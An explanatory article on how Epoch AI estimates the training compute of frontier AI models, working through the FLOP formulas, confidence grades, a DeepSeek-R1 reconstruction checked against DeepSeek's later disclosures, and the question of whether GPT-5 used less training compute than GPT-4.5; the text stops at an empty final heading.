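# How Epoch AI reconstructs the training of frontier AI models

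## What Epoch AI estimates, and the arithmetic it uses

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and publishes estimates of how much computation was used to train particular AI models. It measures this training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a large recent model takes more than 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

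A group of volunteers started Epoch AI's work in 2021 by gathering information on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to the institute's self-description, *Making sense of AI*. It has been an independent nonprofit since early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending for that year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI paid it for benchmarks, evaluations or research, so part of its income comes from companies whose models it studies.

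Epoch AI publishes its estimates in a database of AI models and a newsletter called Gradient Updates. By November 2026 the database covered more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its entries have fixed fields for compute, parameters and data, with notes on how staff reached a figure and a label for its uncertainty. The newsletter began in December 2024, and *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) promised pieces less formal than a research paper, each on a single topic. Its issues give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The two best-known reconstructions, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), are newsletter issues.

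### Why outsiders have to estimate

AI companies mostly keep the amount of compute they use private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training compute was among the most opaque topics. Some companies now disclose less than they used to. For example, AI21 Labs reported 6e23 FLOP for the 2024 edition of the index but gave no figure for 2025.

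Even a model's released weights, the numbers it has learned, don't record how long the training took. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as companies that release weights but disclose little about their practices.

Our World in Data charts training compute since 1950, and most of its points are indirect estimates from Epoch AI. Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that these estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Epoch lists a compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database.

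### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

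All later training is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to the GPT-5 issue, so an estimate of pretraining was close to an estimate of the whole. Newer "reasoning" models learn through RL to work through a problem before answering, which has made post-training large enough to need its own estimate.

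Epoch AI normally uses "training compute" to mean the compute used in the final training run that produces the released model. This excludes experiments and failed attempts, which are expensive. Epoch estimated that final runs made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.

A compute estimate should count only a model's active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. In a "dense" model, that is every parameter. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (the "experts"), and the unused parameters take up memory but add no arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones.

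### Counting operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, sets out two main methods. Epoch prefers to count the operations that the training must have required. For the kind of model that underlies today's chatbots, there is a shortcut:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, adds 4 FLOP because it involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on a layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. If training goes through the dataset more than once,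 its tokens are counted each time.

The shortcut is approximate. Epoch also calculates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0e18 FLOP. Applying the shortcut to that model's 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.5e18, about a third more. Most of the difference comes from the embedding tables, which hold 62 million of the parameters but are used to look up a token's numbers, without any multiplication. In larger models, these tables usually hold a small share of the parameters. The shortcut can also underestimate compute because it omits attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the omission hardly matters until the text approaches 50,000 tokens, where attention takes about as much computation as everything the shortcut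 counts.

For RL, the same reasoning applies to tokens that the model itself generates. An estimator therefore needs to know how many questions the model attempted, how many answers it gave to each, and how long the answers were.

### Counting hardware

The second method starts from the machines:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

First the estimator finds the chip-time. For instance, 128 chips running for two days is 256 chip-days. The manufacturer's documentation then gives the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. That speed depends on the number format, since chips handle shorter, less precise numbers faster, so the estimate can be very uncertain if the developer doesn't report the format. For one medical model, MedBERT, Epoch reckons the missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

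The last input is utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Developers seldom publish the figure, and the database has it for only 63 models. This is the main reason Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

OpenAI's image model iGPT-L is a simple case. The company reported that training it would take a single V100 chip about 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP per second in the number format Epoch assumed. At 30% utilisation, 2,500 days of training comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

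In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods that Epoch AI uses, one based on hardware and the other on model architecture.

Chip-time can also be converted into a cost by multiplying GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by a rental price. The DeepSeek issue uses $2 an hour for the H800, an Nvidia chip. Epoch's database instead spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and adds the cost of energy. Neither figure includes salaries or experiments, so both are well below the full cost of developing a model.

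### One run worked both ways

Take an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6e24 FLOP.

Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 35% utilisation. They deliver 3.5e18 useful FLOP per second, so 6e24 FLOP takes 1.7 million seconds, or about 20 days. That is about 4.8 million GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $9.5 million. An outsider who knew only the chips, the utilisation and the 20 days could multiply them to get about 6e24 FLOP.

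Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B to allow two estimates of its training compute. It reported 1.72 million GPU-hours on A100 chips, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP at an assumed 40% utilisation. It also reported 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which give 8.4e23 FLOP. The two estimates are 9% apart, and a true utilisation of 43% would make them equal. Such agreement is good evidence that a company's figures are sound, because the token count and the GPU-hours are separate disclosures that must be consistent with each other.

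The terms are multiplied together, so an error in one input changes the result by the same factor. If the invented model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its compute would be 9e24 FLOP and its cost $14 million, both 50% higher. Mistaking total for active parameters causes a much larger error. If the model were a mixture of experts with a trillion total parameters, using that total would make the result ten times too high.

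The effect of utilisation depends on whether the estimator starts from GPU-hours or FLOP. For a known number of GPU-hours, higher utilisation means more compute, so across Epoch's typical range of 30–50%, the 4.8 million GPU-hours could mean anything from 5.1e24 to 8.6e24 FLOP. If the FLOP count is known instead, higher utilisation makes the run shorter and cheaper. At 25% utilisation instead of 35%, the invented run would take 28 days and cost $13 million. An error in the hourly price changes the cost estimate but not the FLOP estimate.

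Errors in the inputs also compound. Assuming both 15 trillion tokens and 25% utilisation raises the estimated cost to $20 million, more than twice the first estimate, although neither input changed by more than half.

### Where the inputs come from

An estimate's quality depends mostly on how many assumptions are needed to turn the evidence into inputs for the formula. Technical reports and published weights require the fewest, because a good report gives the number of tokens, chips and hours, and anyone can count the parameters in a released model.

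Company staff know the answer, but their remarks tend to be vague. *AI models*, the main page of Epoch AI's database, mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would have "well over 1 million GPUs" running by the end of the year. According to the GPT-5 issue, this figure probably combined several generations of chip, and without knowing the mix, nobody can convert the number into FLOP per second.

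Press reports of spending are weaker evidence, because the figures are second-hand and their accounting categories may not match what is being estimated. For OpenAI's 2024 spending, the same authors had a report of $3 billion in "compute to train models" and another $1 billion in "research compute amortization", meaning one year's share of a cost spread over several. They were not sure what the second item covered. They assumed its cost was spread over two years, so they doubled it and added the $3 billion, for a total of $5 billion. To estimate the FLOP used to train one model from such a total, an estimator still has to guess that model's share of the spending, the price of a GPU-hour and the utilisation.

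A model's price and speed hint at its size, since smaller models are generally cheaper and faster to run. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used them to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. Using a cost model for running AI on rented chips, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth the size of the original GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters, and said that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One source of error is OpenAI's unknown profit margin. The formula also requires the number of training tokens, which can't be estimated from the price.

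Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores only as a last resort. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. To test the curves, it hides some of the known results and checks how well the curves predict them. The estimates can be wrong because better data and algorithms raise scores without extra compute. DeepSeek V3 beats Llama 3 70B on benchmarks with about half the training compute, so a curve fitted to models like Llama would have greatly overestimated V3's compute. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also recommends excluding these estimates from any study of how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

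When Epoch doesn't have the inputs for either formula, it combines whatever evidence it can find. It may infer the type of chip from the developer and the year, estimate utilisation from similar models, and compare a benchmark-based estimate with what is known about the company's computing resources.

### Confidence grades

Epoch gives its database entries one of three grades, and each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval. A single grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and is set by the least certain of them. For the invented model's 6e24 FLOP, the grades correspond to the following intervals.

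| Grade | Error factor, up or down | Range around 6e24 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 2e24 to 1.8e25 | Reported figures, or only the utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10 | 6e23 to 6e25 | A further gap, such as an unreported number format |
| Speculative | 31 | 1.9e23 to 1.9e26 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Even for the top grade, the upper end of the range is nine times the lower end, and for a Speculative entry it is nearly a thousand times the lower end. Epoch's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it had to work out from second-hand reports.

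## DeepSeek-R1: an estimate from published papers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors dumped technology stocks because they feared such cheap models could threaten companies like Nvidia. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million to train V3, the model R1 is built on, and some people suspected the true figure was much higher.

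Epoch AI published its newsletter issue on R1 in response to this controversy. The author found the suspicion implausible and attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's profit margin. The estimate covers V3's pretraining and the RL that turned V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek had published nearly every input for the pretraining, but the author had to guess several inputs for the RL because DeepSeek had left them out.

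### V3's pretraining

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. That makes 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which brought the total to $5.576 million.

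Counting operations gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP, which the issue rounds to 3e24. Outsiders can check the parameter counts against the configuration file released with the model. V3 has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and every expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. The routed experts hold 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so it uses about 20 billion of those parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts gives roughly the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

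The GPU-hours and the FLOP count imply that the run achieved about 23% of the chips' peak speed. The author assumed that the chips were the PCIe version of the H800, which has a peak of 1.5e15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. At that speed, 2.66 million GPU-hours could have delivered 1.4e25 FLOP. If DeepSeek had a faster version, utilisation was lower.

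This utilisation is well below the 30–50% typical of large runs, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek hid GPU-hours. If the company had used three times as many hours as it reported, its utilisation would have been under 8%. At 40% utilisation, the same training would have taken about 1.5 million hours and cost $3 million. The author concluded that the run's high cost was what needed explaining.

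A company that understated its tokens and its GPU-hours by the same factor would still pass this check. The author answered that 14.8 trillion tokens is normal for a model of this size. Sceptics also cited V3's lead over Llama 3 70B, which the author attributed mainly to V3's better architecture.

### Why the run was expensive

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but creates traffic. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so at each of the 58 layers a token's data usually has to travel to other chips and back. The data is a list of 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each, and a copy goes to each of 8 experts. Over the whole run, the outward trips alone add up to

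2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 1e20 bytes.

The author assumed the worst case, in which all of this data passes over InfiniBand, the network that links separate machines. At about 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 chips, sending the data to the experts would take 11 days and 7 hours. Collecting the experts' results would make the total a few times longer, and the backward pass would double it. Communication could therefore have taken longer than the training run itself, which lasted about 55 days.

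DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of this delay. They scheduled the transfers while the chips were calculating, and they arranged the training so that experts close together in the network tended to be active together. This moved much of the traffic onto NVLink, the link between chips in the same machine, which the author estimated was four times as fast.

The calculation shows why high utilisation is difficult for a model like V3. But traffic may not explain the whole shortfall, since DeepSeek reported overlapping nearly all of its communication with computation. Some of the arithmetic also used longer number formats, which run more slowly than the 8-bit format on which the 1.5e15 peak is based.

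### The reinforcement-learning loop

DeepSeek first applied RL directly to the V3 base model, producing an intermediate model called R1-Zero. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had developed in earlier work. In each round, the model receives a batch of questions and writes several answers to each. For R1-Zero, programs scored the answers by fixed rules, such as whether a maths result matched the known solution or whether code passed its tests. GRPO then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

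**advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation**

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a recent version of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the scores. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

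To estimate the compute, the author counted the operations needed to write each token and then learn from it. Writing a token normally takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. V3 needs about 4, because it stores its record of earlier tokens in a compressed form that saves memory but makes attention more laborious. At around 4,000 to 5,000 tokens of context, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do. The backward pass adds the usual 4 FLOP. If the program uses each answer for only one update, the formula is

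**RL compute ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8**

The author read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of around 4,000 tokens from charts in the R1 paper of January 2025. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so the author borrowed values from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which DeepSeek used GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. Those values were 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, with one update per batch.

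Multiplying everything gives about 6.2e23 FLOP (the issue has 6.1e23), or nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining. At the same 23% utilisation, this would take about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million. The author named the batch size as the largest source of uncertainty and thought 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would halve the estimate.

### Cross-checks and later stages

A model writes its answers one token after another, so RL can be slow even when the chips have capacity to spare. The author therefore estimated how long the run would take. Its 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens each amount to 32 million tokens generated in sequence. At about 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, this would take seven to eight days. That seemed short enough to the author that waiting wouldn't lower utilisation much. For RL to cost as much as pretraining, utilisation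 would have had to fall to about 5%, which the author considered unrealistic.

The other check used DeepSeek's token prices. The estimate implies that the model generated about 2.1 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's original price for V3 output, $1.10 per million tokens, generating them should have cost at most about $2.2 million. At the discounted price of $0.30, it would have cost about $600,000, or close to $1 million including the backward pass.

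Neither check could reveal a mistake in the batch size, because the sequential time calculation doesn't use the number of questions and answers, and the price calculation uses it as an input without testing it.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore returned to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on a small set of readable examples and ran RL again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. The author guessed an average of 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion in total, which is negligible compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3.

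The repeat of the RL was potentially more expensive. If it had cost as much as the first run, the RL total would be $2 million. The author kept the estimate at $1 million because the assumed batch size might be too large and the repeat might have been cheaper than the first run. The author judged this figure about equally likely to be too high or too low. Adding the cost of V3's pretraining brought the estimate for R1 to around $6 million.

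### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. It includes the missing RL settings. The expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same settings and a table of costs. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000.

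The estimate of $1 million was therefore too high by a factor of 3.4. DeepSeek and Epoch assumed the same hourly price, so the whole difference comes from the number of GPU-hours. For R1 including V3, the disclosed costs add up to $5.87 million, close to the estimated $6 million. Most of that agreement comes from pretraining figures that DeepSeek had already published.

The new settings make it possible to test the RL formula itself. DeepSeek published answer lengths only as a chart, so the table keeps the 4,000 tokens the author assumed.

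| R1-Zero | Estimate | With disclosed values | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 times too low |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times too high |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 times too high |
| Tokens written | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion | about 100 times too high |
| RL compute | 6.1e23 FLOP | 6.3e21 FLOP | about 100 times too high |
| Utilisation | 23% | 1.2% (implied) | 20 times too high |
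| H800 hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | 5 times too high |
| Cost | $1 million | $202,000 | 5 times too high |

The author overestimated the amount of arithmetic by a factor of about 100 and the efficiency of the chips by a factor of about 20. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the cost estimate was only five times too high.

The exact factors depend on the answer length, which probably averaged more than 4,000 tokens, because answers became much longer after step 8,200. If the average was 8,000, the compute was about 1.6e22 FLOP, including the extra attention compute, and utilisation was about 3%. The compute estimate would then be about 40 times too high, which is still more than the factor of 31 that Epoch allows for its least certain database entries. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the model would have written 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimated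 token count.

The main mistake was the batch size, and it may have come from an ambiguous sentence in *DeepSeekMath*, which gives a "training batch size" of 1,024 without specifying whether that counts questions or answers. R1's batch size of 512 counts answers, with 16 for each of 32 questions. If the 1,024 also counted answers, there were only 16 questions per step, and the borrowed settings would have given 9.7e21 FLOP, a fairly good estimate. But correcting only the batch size would have made the cost estimate worse, because at 23% utilisation that much compute would have cost only about $16,000, a thirteenth of the true figure.

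Long answers probably explain much of the low utilisation. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the 10,400 steps required 650 rounds of generation. The run lasted 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, an answer that reaches the initial limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes to generate, and one that reaches the later limit of 65,536 takes 22. A few such answers can delay a whole round while most of the chips are nearly idle. The author's check of sequential time used the average length and so missed this effect. Its result of seven to eight days was still close to the actual 198 hours, partly by luck. DeepSeek used 512 chips for the run, a quarter of the cluster the author had in mind.

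The recalculated compute is still somewhat uncertain. The formula leaves out a pass through an older copy of the model, which DeepSeek needed for the penalty. Including it would add roughly a quarter to the FLOP. The disclosed settings also aren't fully consistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps cover 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but DeepSeek's description of the RL data lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. If the smaller number is right and the model did make 1.6 passes, it wrote even fewer tokens.

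The low utilisation also affects how large RL appears relative to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 5% for all of R1's post-training. Both percentages compare GPU-hours. In FLOP, R1-Zero's RL was only about 0.2–0.5% of pretraining. Converting its 101,000 GPU-hours at pretraining's 23% utilisation would give 1.3e23 FLOP, about 8 to 20 times too much. Because pretraining was so much larger, the faulty RL estimate inflated the estimate of R1's total training compute by less than 20%.

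The author was right not to double the cost for the later RL. DeepSeek reports 41,000 hours for R1, about 40% as many as for R1-Zero, and that figure covers both the repeat run and a final RL stage of 1,700 steps that the issue didn't count.

### What the published cost leaves out

After the disclosure, CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1. That sum covers only the training that turned the V3 base model into R1 and excludes the $5.3 million for pretraining.

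A broader objection also applies to the $6 million figure. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis compared it to presenting one part of a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The firm was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. It also noted that developing V3's memory-saving form of attention had taken a team several months and required its own spending on salaries and GPU-hours.

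These figures and DeepSeek's measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The hardware serves many models and experiments over several years, while the $5.576 million is the notional cost of renting chips for one training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" from that figure (ablations remove or change one component to see what it contributes). Similarly, the cost table for R1 lists only H800 hours, although DeepSeek first tried its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips.

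Epoch AI's author acknowledged that the newsletter's estimates have the same limit. The estimates support DeepSeek's account of what the final training runs cost, but they can't show how much a competitor would have to spend to develop a model like R1 from scratch.

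## GPT-5 and GPT-4.5: an estimate without published specifications

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists GPT-5's architecture, training methods and data as undisclosed. Epoch AI therefore had no reported figures to put into a formula, unlike with DeepSeek V3.

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. That would break the pattern of each whole-numbered GPT model using around 100 times as much compute as the one before. The conclusion covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

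### The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

The estimate starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e25 FLOP in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, based on hardware and training time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news publication Transformer, gives leaked figures of about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12e14 FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them could perform at most 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days. Utilisation of 33% gives 2.1e25. Epoch's typical utilisation range of 30–50%, applied to runs of 90 to 100 days, gives between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25. The accuracy of the leak is a larger source of uncertainty than this fairly narrow range.

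For GPT-4.5, Epoch relied on OpenAI's remark that the model was roughly a tenfold step up from GPT-4, which implies about 2e26 FLOP. This fits the naming convention described by OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. They said that each whole number stood for a hundredfold increase, so a half step would be tenfold. But a naming convention is a loose basis for an estimate, and if OpenAI counted better algorithms as part of the step, training took fewer FLOP than this.

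OpenAI could plausibly have done a run of this size. In an analysis of the company's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Performing 2e26 FLOP in that time at 40% utilisation would take between 35,000 and 64,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025.

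Epoch's own list, however, gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP rather than 2e26, which Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. In Epoch's tests, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5. The two figures differ by a factor of 3.1, so they are compatible. Epoch's staff also may not have taken the lower figure literally. In the same list, a note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models, and the list puts Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP.

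### The estimate for GPT-5

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is close to 5e25 FLOP, and Epoch thought the total was probably under 1e26. It assumed that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, so if the total was 5e25, pretraining took between 1.7e25 and 4.5e25. That is about the scale of GPT-4 and within the range of 1e25 to 5e25 that Epoch gives for GPT-4o.

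The range for RL is wide because practice was changing quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up the post-training of reasoning models tenfold every four months. If post-training took 1% as much compute as pretraining in September 2024, then at that pace it would have equalled pretraining by May 2025 and reached more than five times as much by August. With 3e25 FLOP of pretraining, GPT-5 would then have used about 2e26 in total, as much as GPT-4.5. The upper limit of 200% therefore assumes that growth slowed. According to the newsletter, one reason to expect this is that companies can only build new RL tasks and environments so fast.

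DeepSeek's chips ran far less efficiently during RL for DeepSeek-R1 than during pretraining, which is another reason to doubt a very high share for RL. If OpenAI had the same difficulty, even an RL run that cost as much as pretraining would have added much less arithmetic than pretraining did.

It is also unclear what a single estimate of GPT-5's training compute should cover. The product combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes the two models as having different weights and architectures. If OpenAI pretrained them separately, training the whole system took more compute than training either model alone.

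### How firm the ranking is

GPT-5's total training compute is its pretraining compute multiplied by one plus the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. Dividing GPT-4.5's training compute by that factor gives the pretraining compute at which GPT-5's total would equal GPT-4.5's. The thresholds below are a separate calculation and don't come from Epoch.

| RL as a share of GPT-5's pretraining | If GPT-4.5 used 2e26 FLOP | If it used 1e26 | If it used 6.4e25 |
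|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8e26 | 9.1e25 | 5.8e25 |
| 100% | 1.0e26 | 5.0e25 | 3.2e25 |
| 200% | 6.7e25 | 3.3e25 | 2.1e25 |

If GPT-4.5 used 2e26 FLOP, GPT-5 is unlikely to have used more. Even if GPT-5's RL used twice as much compute as its pretraining, the pretraining would have to exceed 6.7e25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's and above the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 used only 6.4e25 FLOP, the two models are almost equally likely to have used more compute. GPT-5 would match that total with a pretraining run the size of GPT-4's, followed by RL with twice that compute.

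The conclusion therefore depends more on OpenAI's tenfold remark than on anything known about GPT-5. "Very likely" seems fair if one accepts the remark. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the central figures differ by a factor of four, while Epoch allows for a factor of ten of uncertainty in a single database entry graded "Likely".

### Why OpenAI might have used less

In their September 2025 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Edelman, Denain, Sevilla and Ho attributed the drop to post-training. They argued that post-training used to be small. If a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. With the new reasoning techniques, they held, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, so a company short of compute would start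 with post-training.

They also estimated that these techniques let a company cut pretraining to about a tenth and get the same performance. In their illustration, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and a model trained this way matches it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

These calculations are weak evidence. In their notes, the authors describe the factor of ten as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. They also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which they put at around $500 million, so the $200 million figure may be far too low. The illustration also doesn't match the FLOP estimates. It makes the newer model about nine times cheaper to train, but 5e25 is a quarter of 2e26. The calculations show how a smaller model could have caught up, but they don't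 measure how much OpenAI saved.

OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, so better returns don't explain why it stopped where it did. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. RL requires many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive with a large model because the model has to be run on the tasks. RL also needs high-quality training data, which takes time to design and collect.

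OpenAI was under pressure to release something. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch's researchers suspected that GPT-4.5 had begun as an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he called "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

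This account is plausible, but it is an outside interpretation of OpenAI's motives. The Transformer article largely agrees, but it isn't independent support because its author copy-edited the Epoch issue.

The article also cites a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold step from GPT-4 would have required at least 1e27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that such a run would occupy about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and customers. This is a good reason not to train a model several times larger than GPT-4.5, but a weaker reason for using less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already managed a run of that size with fewer chips.

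### Cheaper answers and borrowed compute

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted a model cheap to run. A small model saves money on every answer, and OpenAI made GPT-5 available to all ChatGPT users. OpenAI was clearly paying attention to efficiency, since its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3, its earlier reasoning model, with 50–80% fewer output tokens. In Interconnects' view, too, OpenAI combined several models mostly to balance cost against user experience.

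Edelman and colleagues accepted that running costs may have played a part but weren't sure how large. They pointed out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model would be just as cheap to serve, so low running costs don't require a low training budget. But OpenAI would have had to train the large model first, and would still have faced the limits on time and compute.

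The two explanations are also hard to separate. RL consists largely of having the model write answers, so a model that is cheap to serve is also cheap to train with RL. OpenAI's choice of a smaller model is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Distillation also makes it harder to define a model's training compute. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asked whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5's training data included machine-generated text, but the model that produced it is unknown. If it was GPT-4.5, counting that model's 2e26 FLOP would raise GPT-5's total to 2.5e26, above GPT-4.5's own total.

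Counting only the compute used to generate the data would change the estimate much less. A model with a trillion active parameters, using 2 FLOP per parameter per token, would need 2e24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 4% of the estimate for GPT-5. The ranking therefore holds under Epoch's usual definition of training compute, but not under every reasonable definition.

### What the loss curves add

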